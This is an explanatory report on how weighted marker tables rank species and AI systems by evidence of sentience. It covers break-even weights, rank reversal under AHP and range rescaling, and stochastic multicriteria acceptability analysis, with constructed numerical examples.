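# Rank reversal and weight sensitivity in rankings of sentience across species and AI systems

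## How weighted markers become a ranking of species or AI systems

Sentience is the capacity for subjective experience, above all for feelings such as pain and pleasure. A sentience ranking orders species, AI systems or both, usually by the strength of the evidence that each is sentient. Lawmakers have to judge that evidence when they decide which animals a welfare law should cover, and so do charities that divide a budget between pigs, chickens and fish.

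Researchers infer sentience from markers, which are observable traits that they take as evidence of it, because no instrument detects it directly. Cuttlefish brush their arms over a spot where an experimenter has injected acid, and stop when the experimenter applies a local anaesthetic. Hermit crabs sometimes abandon a shell in which they have received a small shock, and their willingness to leave seems to depend on how good the shell is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both findings in *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness*, a supplement to its main entry, *Animal Consciousness*. The main entry compares markers to the shininess of gold, which makes a lump worth testing even though many shiny things are not gold. It adds that even a large set of markers is unlikely to be sufficient for consciousness.

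For AI systems, the markers are mostly design features. In 2023, Butlin and colleagues derived fourteen of them from several scientific theories of consciousness. According to *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), their working hypothesis was computational functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on performing the right computations, regardless of what material performs them.

### From a table to an order

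The analyst lists the candidates (the species or systems under comparison) in rows and the markers in columns, and enters a score in each cell, here between 0 and 1. Each marker then receives a weight, its share of influence on the total. Weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. A candidate's total is the weighted sum of its scores:

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s₁ is its score on the first marker, w₁ is that marker's weight, and so on. Sorting the totals gives the ranking. The formula is the standard one in the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), whose running example is the choice of a crisis response and training centre.

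| Species | Behaviour | Brain anatomy | Total, behaviour weight 0.5 | Total, behaviour weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

*Constructed example with invented scores; own calculations.*

With equal weights, animal A ranks above animal B. Shifting a tenth of the weight from behaviour to anatomy puts B above A, even though the evidence about both animals is unchanged.

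### Break-even weights and dominance

The point at which A and B change places is easy to find by hand. Call the weight on behaviour w, so that anatomy has 1 − w. The two species tie when

0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.5w + 0.6(1 − w)

which simplifies to 0.3 + 0.6w = 0.6 − 0.1w, then to 0.7w = 0.3, and so w = 3/7, or about 0.43. This is the break-even weight. Above it A comes first, below it B does. The same sum is quicker as a comparison of leads: A leads by 0.4 on behaviour, B leads by 0.3 on anatomy, and they tie when 0.4w equals 0.3(1 − w).

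People do disagree about which markers deserve the most weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over fish pain in which one group of sceptics argues that fish cannot feel pain because they have no cerebral cortex or equivalent. Their opponents cite behaviour. Injured trout, goldfish and zebrafish rub the affected area and do so less under anaesthesia, and pike can avoid artificial lures for up to a year after being hooked once. A reader persuaded by the cortex argument would put most of the weight on anatomy, and a table of markers gives that reader no reason to change the weighting.

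C, by contrast, ranks above D under every weighting. It leads by 0.4 on behaviour and by 0.1 on anatomy, so its lead in the total is 0.4w + 0.1(1 − w), which runs from 0.1 to 0.4. Decision analysts say that one candidate dominates another when it scores at least as high on every marker and higher on at least one, in which case no weighting can put it below the other.

With only two markers, the weight space (the set of all possible weightings) is a line from 0 to 1. C never falls below B, and B never falls below D. A is last when behaviour has a weight under 2/7. As that weight rises, A passes D at 2/7, B at 3/7 and C at 3/4, where it becomes first (own calculation). The table therefore fixes the order of the three species but gives almost no information about where A belongs among them.

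With more than two markers there is no single break-even weight, because weight taken from one marker can go to any of the others. Analysts therefore have to state how they redistribute it. The British government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives a worked example with four policy options and four criteria. Under weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, the leading option scores 85 and the runner-up 78.5. Under weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent, they score 82.5 and 83, so the runner-up moves ahead. If the weights change in a straight line from the first set to the second, the two options tie when the second criterion's weight reaches about 59.3 per cent (own calculation).

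### Choices that have no agreed answer

Before anyone can calculate a ranking, someone has to choose the markers, and people choose them according to the theory of consciousness they favour. Those drawn to global workspace theory, on which a mental state is conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its other processes, look for working memory, attention and the integration of different senses. Supporters of integrated information theory doubt that functional markers of any kind are relevant and look at physical structure instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a list of markers will reflect theoretical commitments even when its compiler avoids stating any. Leaving a marker out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so choosing the markers already sets some of the weights.

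Scores then need a common scale. Reviewers often grade evidence in words such as "lean yes" and "likely yes", and somebody must decide what number each phrase stands for. Somebody must also choose how to normalise measurements in different units, which means rescaling them so that they can be added. One method gives the best candidate in the table 1 and the worst 0, while another fixes the ends of the scale in advance. People may also be tempted to treat the sums as ratios. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which deals with how minded AI systems appear and not with sentience, scores each trait 1, 2 or 3, adds up the scores, and counts a system with 10 points as twice as minded as one with 7. The sums determine the order of the two systems, but the multiple of two depends on the rule used to convert points into mindedness.

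On weights, the Government Analysis Function warns against asking people how important each criterion sounds. Suppose all candidates are nearly alike on some marker that everyone considers important. Rescaling from 0 to 1 stretches the small gap to full width, and a heavy weight then lets it decide the order. The recommended remedy is swing weighting, in which people judge how much the step from the worst to the best score on each marker matters. For comparing animals, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons*, suggest a Delphi panel: experts answer a questionnaire, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. (They are after welfare range, the distance between the best and worst an animal can fare, but the table has the same form.)

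When officials use weights to choose a site, the weights represent their preferences. In a sentience table, a marker's weight is instead a claim about how strongly a trait indicates feeling, so a panel can agree on the weight and still be mistaken. The borrowed method tends to obscure this difference.

A weighted sum of markers is valid only if the trade-off between any two markers does not depend on a third. According to the Government Analysis Function, a practical sign that this condition may not hold is that people answer "it depends" when asked about a trade-off. Experts on animal minds may well answer that way. For example, wound-tending might count for a lot in an animal whose brain integrates information from several senses, but for little in one where a local reflex could produce it.

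How to handle missing evidence may be the choice that matters most for poorly studied animals. Gaffney and colleagues consider a species that scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on three markers and has no data on a fourth, with all four weighted equally. Ignoring the gap gives an average of 0.3. They also consider filling it with the score of the species it is being compared with; if that score is 0.8, the average becomes 0.425. Counting the gap as zero gives 0.225. A rival with a total of 0.28 would rank above this species under the last rule and below it under the first two. (The last two averages and the rival are this report's additions.)

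These rules reflect a philosophical disagreement about what missing markers show. Branding's *Can a marker approach exclude?* distinguishes a "symmetry" view, on which organisms that lack the markers probably are not conscious, from an "asymmetry" view, on which missing markers do not justify that conclusion. A blank cell can also mean either that experimenters looked for a marker and reported negative results, as with taste-aversion learning in amphibians, or that few studies have tested for it directly, as with spiders. A table that enters 0 in both cases does not distinguish between them.

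Finally, an analyst who does not want to pick one theory can score the candidates under each theory and take a weighted average of the results. If the scores are plain weighted sums, this is the same as averaging the marker weights. Suppose one theory puts 0.8 of its weight on behaviour and another puts 0.2. If the first theory gets weight p and the second gets 1 − p, the average weight on behaviour is 0.2 + 0.6p, and species A overtakes species B once p passes 8/21, about 38 per cent (own calculation). Theory weights can also change real estimates substantially. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, obtained probabilities of consciousness for current chatbots from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how they spread belief across theories and how they read the evidence.

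Researchers who share the same evidence can still disagree. When the four members of Rethink Priorities' invertebrate team, including Waldhorn and Davis, set out their views on the taxa they had studied together, two gave numerical estimates, one gave a qualitative ranking, and one argued that it was too early for useful estimates.

### Weights, candidates and scores

People who call a ranking "robust" may have any of several tests in mind. The break-even weight shows only whether the order changes when the weights change and everything else stays the same.

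Adding a species or AI system to the ranking can reverse the order of two others if the scoring scale depends on which candidates are included. Decision analysts call this rank reversal. It cannot happen when scores and weights are fixed, because each candidate's total then depends only on its own scores and those weights.

A third problem is that scores are uncertain. The usual way to examine this is Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs to show how much the results vary. In the example of A and B, suppose the weights are equal, no species is added, and A's anatomy score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, with an average of 0.3. A beats B whenever that score exceeds 0.2, which happens in three quarters of the draws (own calculation). B leads in the other quarter, even though the weights are unchanged.

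Simulations often vary several things at once. In the design of Gaffney and colleagues, each run uses the weights of one randomly chosen expert. For each marker, it then picks one paper, favouring the more credible ones, and draws a score from it. The result of the run is the weighted average of these scores, and at least 10,000 runs produce a histogram for each species. The histogram's width reflects both disagreement among experts and uncertainty in the evidence. To learn which of the two could change the ranking, an analyst would have to hold one fixed and rerun the simulation.

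### A stable order can still be wrong

All of these tests take the choice of markers as given. Gaffney and colleagues discuss emotional contagion, the spread of an emotional state from one animal to another, as a possible marker. It may suit animals that live in groups, but it is practically useless for octopuses or silkworms. Including it would count against them without any positive reason to think that they feel less.

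Suppose every column has this fault. In a constructed example, a social species scores 0.7 on each of two markers, and a solitary species scores 0.6 and 0.5. The social species scores higher on both, so it ranks first under every weighting. But if sociability alone accounts for 0.3 of each of its scores, its corrected scores are both 0.4, and the solitary species should rank first instead. Varying the weights would not have revealed the error. This kind of error is plausible because researchers validate many welfare measures against humans, and Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* summarises an argument that the marker method as a whole favours more highly developed animals.

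Fragile orders, for their part, can be correct. If behaviour really deserves a weight of 0.45, then A really does belong just above B.

### Where the tools come from

The tests belong to multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria. Decision theorists have developed it systematically since the 1980s, according to *Opuntia in México*, a study that uses it to choose areas for conservation. Governments use it to assess sites and policies, and drug assessors use it to assess medicines. IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)* describes a version that simulates uncertain scores and lets the weights take any values, with case studies on the drugs rimonabant, telithromycin and warfarin. Such checks on rankings are common. Of the 54 studies in *A Rapid Literature Review of Multi-Criteria Decision Support Methods*,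 which covers the ranking of health threats, 37 analysed uncertainty; 21 varied the weights and 12 varied the scores.

Sentience research has adopted the scoring table and some of the simulation methods used in decision analysis. Rethink Priorities' *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status* proposed weighted proxies with a sensitivity analysis, a project estimated to take 5,000 to 7,000 hours. Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, later ran Monte Carlo simulations for eighteen organisms. But seven searches of the web, a preprint archive and PubMed found no published study that applies stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) or a formal rank-reversal test to a table of sentience markers. The searches were not exhaustive, so one may exist.

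The most similar studies rank countries, not species or AI systems. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) scores how prepared jurisdictions are for the possibility of sentient AI. Replacing its weights with equal ones barely changed the order (rank correlation 0.995), and the United Kingdom and the European Union stayed in the top two places under every weighting tried. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) applied SMAA, which draws weights at random, to countries' AI development, and the resulting ranking differed significantly from the published one.

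## How adding a species can reverse the order of two others

Suppose a team ranks crabs above bees, then adds octopuses while keeping the same weights and the same data on crabs and bees. If bees now rank above crabs, this is a rank reversal. Some papers use the term more broadly. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), for example, also applies it to changes that result from a different comparison scale or weighting procedure.

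### Belton and Gear's example

The systematic study of rank reversal began in 1983, when Belton and Gear criticised the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), Thomas Saaty's widely used decision method. In AHP, users compare options two at a time on each criterion. The method turns these comparisons into scores and, in its original form, rescales the scores to sum to one on each criterion.

Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, reproduce the example. It has three criteria of equal weight.

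| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total, three options | Total, with copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

The raw scores on criterion 1 sum to 11, so A, B and C receive 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. On criterion 2 they receive 9/11, 1/11 and 1/11, and on criterion 3, where the sum is 18, they receive 8/18, 9/18 and 1/18. Averaged over the three criteria, B leads A by 0.47 to 0.45. Belton and Gear then added an exact copy of B, which raises the sums to 20, 12 and 27. Dividing the raw scores by these new sums puts A ahead of B by 0.37 to 0.29.

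The copy has this effect because it increases the sum most on the criterion where B is strong. On criterion 1, B's strong criterion, the copy nearly doubles the sum, so B's lead over A shrinks from 8/11 to 8/20. On criterion 2, where A is strong, the copy adds only one point to the sum, so A's lead shrinks only from 8/11 to 8/12.

Dividing a column by its sum also changes how much each raw point in it is worth, and so changes the effective weights. Applied to the raw scores, the three nominally equal weights are about 38, 38 and 23 per cent before the copy is added and 29, 49 and 22 per cent afterwards (own calculation). Adding the copy therefore shifts considerable weight to the criterion on which A does best, even if the person doing the ranking believes the weights are fixed.

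Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the highest score in its column instead. A copy cannot raise that maximum, so B stays ahead of A, by 0.70 to 0.67. The order can still reverse if the added option differs from the others and raises a maximum. If the fourth option scores 12, 1 and 1, the maximum on criterion 1 rises from 9 to 12 and A overtakes B, by 0.66 to 0.62, although the new option ranks only third (own calculation). Triantaphyllou and Mann showed in 1989 that such options produce contradictions under both the original and revised methods.

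### The same effect in a table of markers

Reversals can occur under any rule that takes its scale from the candidates in the table, not only under the AHP. One common rule of this kind gives the lowest observed score 0 and the highest 1. The example below applies it to two equally weighted markers.

| Species | Marker 1 | Marker 2 | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
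| B | 4 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 8 | 10 | – | 1.00 |

*Constructed example with invented scores; own calculations.*

Without D, species A's rescaled scores on markers 1 and 2 are 1 and 0.4, and B's are 0.5 and 1. D raises the top score on marker 2 from 5 to 10, so A's rescaled score on that marker falls to 0.2 and B's to 0.5. B's lead on marker 2 halves from 0.6 to 0.3, while A's lead on marker 1 stays at 0.5, so A now ranks above B. *Resolving Rank Reversal in TOPSIS* (Shyur and Shih, 2024) gives the general formula. When a new entry has the highest score on one criterion, every other entry's rescaled score on that criterion is multiplied by the old range divided by the new range (here 5/10), and scores on the other criteria don't change. In this table, any added species scoring above 6 on marker 2 and no more than 8 on marker 1 puts A ahead of B (own calculation).

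Without D, A and B tie when marker 1 has a weight of 6/11, or about 0.55. With D, they tie at 0.375. Equal weights lie between these two values, so adding D reverses the order of A and B. Drawing thousands of random weightings would not expose the problem, because every draw uses the same rows.

Removing C also changes the result, even though C scores zero on every marker. With only A and B in the table, each gets 1 on its better marker and 0 on the other, so they tie at 0.50. B's lead over A therefore depends on C, which in a real table might be a sponge included as a baseline.

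Adding a species cannot reverse the order of two others if the weights are fixed and each column records only whether a marker is present (1) or absent (0). A's lead over B is then the weighted sum of the differences between their scores, which a third species does not affect. Wang and Luo's *On rank reversal in decision analysis* (2009) nevertheless reports reversals in simple additive weighting, another name for the weighted sum. Aires and Ferreira's *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2018) reports that a simulation by Zanakis and colleagues found none. Since adding up fixed scores cannot cause a reversal, the difference must come from how the scores were prepared.

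For graded scores, the equivalent is to fix the bounds of each scale in advance. Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues do this in *The SPOTIS Rank Reversal Free Method for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Support*, then measure each option's distance from an ideal point. In their example, removing one of four options doesn't change the other distances, and adding a fifth places it between two existing ones. They consider the choice of bounds an open problem and suggest asking experts, then checking how much the result depends on the bounds the experts give.

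In the marker table, the order of A and B depends entirely on the bounds chosen for the scales. If both scales run from 0 to 10, A leads B by 0.50 to 0.45. If marker 2 instead runs from 0 to 5, B leads by 0.70 to 0.60 (own calculation). Fixing the bounds guarantees that adding a row will not change the order, but it does not ensure that the order is correct.

Another remedy is to let the scale change and adjust the weights to match. When D doubles the range of marker 2, the step from worst to best on that marker also doubles, so swing weighting would double its weight relative to marker 1. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, B leads again, by 0.50 to 0.47 (own calculation). *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) recommends this kind of link between rescaling and weighting. But somebody then has to revise the weights whenever a species is added or removed.

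The same work discusses a different cause of order changes, which Finan and Hurley discovered in 2002. Removing a criterion on which all options score the same can change the order of the options. Suppose a table gives half its weight to behaviour and half to anatomy. The behavioural half is split equally between wound-tending and withdrawal from harm, and every species shows withdrawal. Species A leads species B by 0.6 on wound-tending, and B leads A by 0.4 on anatomy, so B is ahead overall by 0.20 to 0.15. If an analyst drops withdrawal because it doesn't distinguish between the species, and gives its weight to wound-tending, A moves ahead by 0.30 to 0.20 (own calculation). B would have stayed ahead if the analyst had shared the freed weight among all the remaining markers in proportion to their existing weights.

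### Dividing by a reference species

Two species can also switch order even if no new species is added. Suppose two models estimate how much various animals can feel, each in its own units. To combine them, an analyst divides each model's estimates by its estimate for a reference species, then averages the results.

| Species | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average relative to humans | Average relative to C |
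|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 5.50 |
| A | 2 | 6 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0.35 | 2.15 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

*Constructed example with invented scores; own calculations.*

A leads B by 0.40 to 0.35 when the estimates are relative to humans, but B leads A by 2.15 to 1.30 when they are relative to C. C also drops from second place to last. C's estimate in model 2 is ten times its estimate in model 1, so dividing by C shrinks model 2's numbers tenfold compared with model 1's. The analyst meant to weight the models equally, but dividing by C effectively gives model 1 ten elevenths of the total weight.

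When humans are the reference, the order of two animals depends on the human score under each model. Humans still seem the safer reference because people know more about human experience than about any other kind. If the human score under model 2 were 20 instead of 10 and every animal's score stayed the same, B would lead A by 0.275 to 0.25 (own calculation).

Using the geometric mean (the square root of the two ratios multiplied together) removes the dependence, because the reference species cancels out from the comparison of A with B. In this example, A and B tie under any reference, since 2 × 6 equals 4 × 3. Aires and Ferreira report that several decision analysts proposed a multiplicative version of the AHP to avoid reversals. Multiplying is awkward for sentience, because if a single model puts an insect at zero, the insect's combined estimate is zero regardless of the other models' estimates.

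### Three tests for a ranking method

In a real decision, nobody knows which option is truly best, so a ranking method can't be checked against the right answer. In *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods*, Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) instead check whether a method contradicts itself, using three tests from Triantaphyllou's earlier work. A method that rescales to the observed range can fail all three.

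The worsening test replaces a candidate that is not in first place with a worse one. The leader and the order of the unchanged candidates should stay the same. If we add species E, which scores 0 on marker 1 and 9 on marker 2, to A, B and C from the marker table, A leads with 0.61, followed by B with 0.53 and E in third place with 0.50. If E's score on marker 2 then drops from 9 to 5, B overtakes A, by 0.75 to 0.70, although nothing else has changed (own calculation).

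The transitivity test ranks candidates in separate pairs and checks whether X beats Z when X beats Y and Y beats Z. Suppose X, Y and Z score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three equally weighted markers. When only two candidates are compared, rescaling gives 1 to the higher score on each marker and 0 to the lower, however small the gap, so the candidate ahead on two of the three markers wins. X therefore beats Y and Y beats Z, but Z beats X (own calculation).

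The recomposition test combines the results for the pairs into a ranking and compares it with the original. B leads A when C is in the table, but the two tie when the analyst compares them alone, so the rankings differ. A weighted sum of fixed scores passes all three tests.

Wang and Triantaphyllou applied the tests to ELECTRE II and III, which decide for each pair of options whether one "outranks" the other and then derive a ranking from all these comparisons. In a case with five possible sites for a wastewater plant in Ireland, a program lowered the third-placed site by one point on every criterion, and the second-placed site rose to tie for first. Wang and Triantaphyllou also generated 10,000 random problems for each of 450 combinations of method and table size, and found that changes of leader usually became more common as the number of options grew. Aires and Ferreira report that, of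 ten published applications, six failed the worsening test, nine failed the transitivity test, and the tenth failed the recomposition test.

Figueira and Roy replied in 2009 that outranking methods need not be transitive, and that this is a weakness only for someone who insists in advance that preferences should be transitive. This reply is somewhat convincing for preferences but much less so for sentience, because if a crab is more likely to be sentient than a bee, and a bee more likely than a worm, then the crab must be more likely than the worm.

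*Algorithmic Detection of Rank Reversals, Transitivity Violations, and Decomposition Inconsistencies* (Borda, Cabral and colleagues, 2025) adds the tests to Scikit-Criteria, a free Python library for decision analysis, so analysts no longer have to program them themselves. The library's worsening test lowers the scores of each candidate below the leader in turn by random amounts, each no larger than the gap to the next candidate down, and repeats this as often as the user wants. In the example with E, the program would lower the 9 by between 0 and 9. B would take the lead whenever the drop exceeded 3, which would happen in about two thirds of the runs that worsen E (own calculation).

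To measure transitivity, the software counts three-way cycles, such as the one among X, Y and Z, and divides by the largest number that n candidates could produce. That maximum is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even, so three candidates can form at most one cycle and eighteen can form at most 240. To rebuild a ranking from pairwise comparisons that contain cycles, the software removes comparisons until no cycle remains. It does this in several ways and shows how much each candidate's rank varies.

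The treatment of ties matters when the candidates are animals, because yes-or-no markers are likely to produce many ties. By default, the program awards a tied pair to whichever candidate comes first in the list. A and B tie when compared alone, so the rebuilt ranking would put A first and fail the test, but it would have passed if the analyst had listed B before A (own calculation). Borda and colleagues warn that when ties are frequent, the tie-breaking rule can in effect replace the ranking method.

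Users can also have the software remove dominated candidates before ranking and place them jointly last. This is sensible for choosing one site out of five, but in a table where humans score highest on every marker, it would put all the other animals jointly last.

### Which methods reverse, and why

Aires and Ferreira reviewed 130 journal articles on rank reversal published from 1980 to 2015 and found it in all the main families of methods. They distinguish five types, and the most studied occurs when a candidate is added or removed.

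| Method | How it ranks | Articles | Main causes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHP | Weighted sum of scores from paired comparisons | 99 | Rescaling; how the method combines scores; criterion weights; misuse; uncertain judgements; dependence between criteria and options |
| PROMETHEE | Average margin of preference over the other options | 4 | Small differences between options' margins |
| TOPSIS | Closeness to an ideal option and distance from a worst one | 3 | Rescaling; taking the ideal from the options in the table |
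| ELECTRE | Pattern of outranking between pairs | 3 | The step that turns the pattern into a ranking |

*Compiled from Aires and Ferreira; another 21 articles dealt with other methods or with several at once.*

The article counts measure how much attention each method has received, not how often it reverses rankings. Aires and Ferreira concluded that, outside the AHP, the literature still lacked a convincing explanation of why reversals happen. Shyur and Shih have since worked out part of the mathematics for TOPSIS. They also complain that many studies rely on simple made-up examples or simulations, which leaves the practical importance of reversals unclear.

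In simulations comparing eight methods, Zanakis and colleagues observed more reversals with more candidates, while the number of criteria mattered less. They also saw more reversals under equal weights than under random weights. Both results are relevant to sentience tables, which tend to grow as researchers study more species and for which equal weights are an obvious default. Aires and Ferreira advise caution about comparing methods this way, since decision analysts disagree about whether rankings from different methods are comparable.

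### The dispute over legitimate reversals

In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, Saaty argues that a new option can legitimately reverse the order of the old ones when people lack the experience to set standards beforehand and have to compare the options with one another. If they can rate each option against such standards, adding one should not change the order of the others.

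In one of his examples, a woman likes two hats equally well. When the shop assistant finds a second copy of one, the woman buys the other to avoid meeting someone in the same hat. In another, from Luce and Raiffa, a man in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon over steak. When he learns that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs, both of which he detests, he switches to steak, because in his experience only good restaurants serve those dishes.

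Both people behave sensibly, but their reasons do not apply to Belton and Gear's example. The second copy makes one hat less rare, which Saaty represents by entering new judgements of rareness. The diner has learned something about the quality of the steak. In Belton and Gear's table, A and B keep their raw scores, and the copy of B provides no information about either.

Saaty's hiring example is closer. Jack ranks above Susan because the company badly needs his computer skills, even though Susan is better at everything else. The company then hires John, who also has computer skills, and Susan now ranks above Jack. Only the number of people with computer skills has changed, not anyone's abilities. Scores that sum to one are a reasonable model of scarcity here, because they make a strength count for less as more candidates have it.

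Belton and Gear, and later Dyer, blamed the reversals on scaling. Dyer called AHP rankings "arbitrary" and argued that the weights and the scores should refer to the same range of values. Saaty and Vargas objected that Belton and Gear's revised method also reversed rankings. Belton and Gear replied in 1985 that it does not if one adjusts the weights accordingly. The calculations above support their arithmetic, since adjusting the weights restored B's lead in the marker table.

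Pérez's *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes a middle position, concluding that reversal does not in itself invalidate the method but makes it necessary to identify the situations that suit it. Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, argues from simulations that scores from paired comparisons are only estimates, so examples that treat them as exact prove nothing. Estimation error is a good reason to distrust B's original lead of 0.47 to 0.45, but it does not explain why adding an exact copy of B should turn a near tie into a clear lead for A.

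### Legitimate and illegitimate reversals in sentience rankings

Whether a crab feels pain does not depend on which other species are in the table, and wound-tending does not become a weaker sign of pain just because more of the listed species do it. But if scores must sum to one, each species gets less credit for wound-tending when more of them do it. The order of crabs and octopuses could then depend on whether the team enters crabs as one row or as five rows with identical scores, as in Belton and Gear's example of the copied option.

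A new species can still legitimately change the order if it adds information, as the snails did. Suppose reviewers think wound-tending is eight times as probable in a sentient animal as in a non-sentient one, and that learning to avoid a harmful place is four times as probable. Species A shows only the wound-tending and B only the learning. If the reviewers start from a 0.2 probability of sentience for each species and treat missing markers as neutral, they arrive at 0.67 for A and 0.50 for B.

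They then study a simple organism that they have independent grounds to think is not sentient, and find that it also tends its wounds. If they now think wound-tending is only twice as likely in a sentient animal as in a non-sentient one, A falls to 0.33 and ranks below B (own calculation). The lower ratio should apply to every species that tends its wounds, because the reviewers have learned something about the marker itself. They need the independent grounds because, if they doubted the organism's sentience only because it is unlike humans, they would be discounting the evidence to fit a prejudice.

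Deleting the new row distinguishes a legitimate change in order from an artefact. Removing D from the marker table puts B back in the lead, although the reviewers have lost no information, so that change was an artefact. The change that followed the simple organism's addition was legitimate, because A stays below B even after the organism is removed and the reviewers still know what they learned from it.

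Saaty's own rules point towards fixed scales here. He says that rank should be preserved when the criteria do not depend on the options, the weights are set in advance and new options can arrive at any time. A government or charity that expects to assess more species later is roughly in this position. The Digital Consciousness Model, which estimates the probability that a system is conscious, scores each system separately, so a new entry leaves the other estimates unchanged. A defender of relative comparison could answer that, without agreed standards for sentience, comparing animals with one another is the best anyone can do. But a lack of standards is a reason for wider uncertainty about the crab, not for letting its score depend on which other animals are assessed.

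Saaty also allows a reversal when the new option introduces a new criterion. Adding an AI system to a table of animals might well do that, since many of the proposed markers for AI are design features that nobody has scored in crabs or bees. Once someone has scored both animals on the new markers, their order may change for good reasons. Until then, it may change merely because of the rule for filling blank cells.

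## Trying every possible weighting on a table of markers

Fixing the scales stops a new species from reversing the order of two others, but it doesn't determine the weights. A single break-even weight is enough to test them in a table with two markers, but not in a longer one. In stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), the analyst tries a large random sample of weightings and counts how often each candidate ranks first, rather than asking people for weights and calculating a winner.

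Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, designed the method for groups whose members need not state any preferences. According to Calder (2013), in *Player performance evaluation in rugby using Stochastic Multi-Criteria Acceptability Analysis*, a planned cargo harbour in Helsinki prompted the work because the many parties involved had different priorities. The original version counted only first places, which favours extreme candidates and can hide a good compromise. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) therefore counts every rank.

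### The procedure and its four measures

For a table of sentience markers, the analyst would proceed as follows.

1. Draw a weighting at random from the weight space, giving every weighting the same chance.
2. Draw a value for each uncertain score from a probability distribution that describes the uncertainty.
3. Calculate every candidate's weighted sum and rank the candidates.
4. Repeat many times, often 10,000 or more, and tally the results.

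One way to carry out step 1 is to break an imaginary stick of length 1 at n − 1 random points, where n is the number of markers, and use the lengths of the pieces, from left to right, as the weights. Drawing n separate random numbers between 0 and 1 and dividing each by their sum instead would produce too many weightings close to equal weights.

Step 2 goes wrong if the errors in the scores are correlated and the analyst draws them separately. Tervonen (2007), in *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, describes a comparison of lift systems for a tall building. The performance measurements were highly correlated, so the team drew them jointly to avoid biased results. In a table of animals, a generous definition of wound-tending might inflate every species' score. Separate draws would then exaggerate the chance that two species change places.

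With K draws, the four main measures are:

Rank acceptability: bᵢʳ = (draws in which candidate i takes rank r) / K

Pairwise winning share: pᵢⱼ = (draws in which Vᵢ > Vⱼ) / K

Central weight vector: wᵢᶜ = the average of all the drawn weightings under which i ranks first

Confidence factor: pᵢᶜ = the share of score draws in which i ranks first when the weights stay fixed at wᵢᶜ

V is again the weighted sum. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, write the first two measures as integrals over the weight space. The tallies approximate these integrals closely. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of any share is at most half a percentage point.

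### A worked table

| Species | Wound-tending | Avoidance learning | Brain anatomy | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.33 |

*Constructed example with invented scores on fixed scales; own calculations.*

With three markers, the possible weightings form a triangle, and areas within it can replace random draws. Each corner puts all the weight on one marker. For example, A leads B by 0.3 on wound-tending but trails by 0.4 on learning and 0.2 on anatomy. On the edge between the wound-tending and learning corners, they tie where learning has a weight of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or 3/7. On the edge between the wound-tending and anatomy corners, they tie where anatomy has a weight of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 3/5. A therefore beats B in a triangle at the wound-tending corner that covers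 3/7 × 3/5 of the whole, or about 26 per cent. Repeating this for the other pairs gives the full table of ranks.

| Species | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.7% | 12.0% | 35.8% | 26.5% | 2.63 |
| B | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.72 |
| C | 46.7% | 15.6% | 32.1% | 5.6% | 1.97 |
| D | 0% | 0% | 32.1% | 67.9% | 3.68 |

*Exact rank acceptabilities for the constructed example, with all weightings equally likely; own calculations.*

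C comes first most often, but B never falls below second place. The original SMAA would have underrated a compromise candidate like B. Head to head, B beats C in only 53 per cent of the weight space, A in 74 per cent, and D, which it dominates, in all of it.

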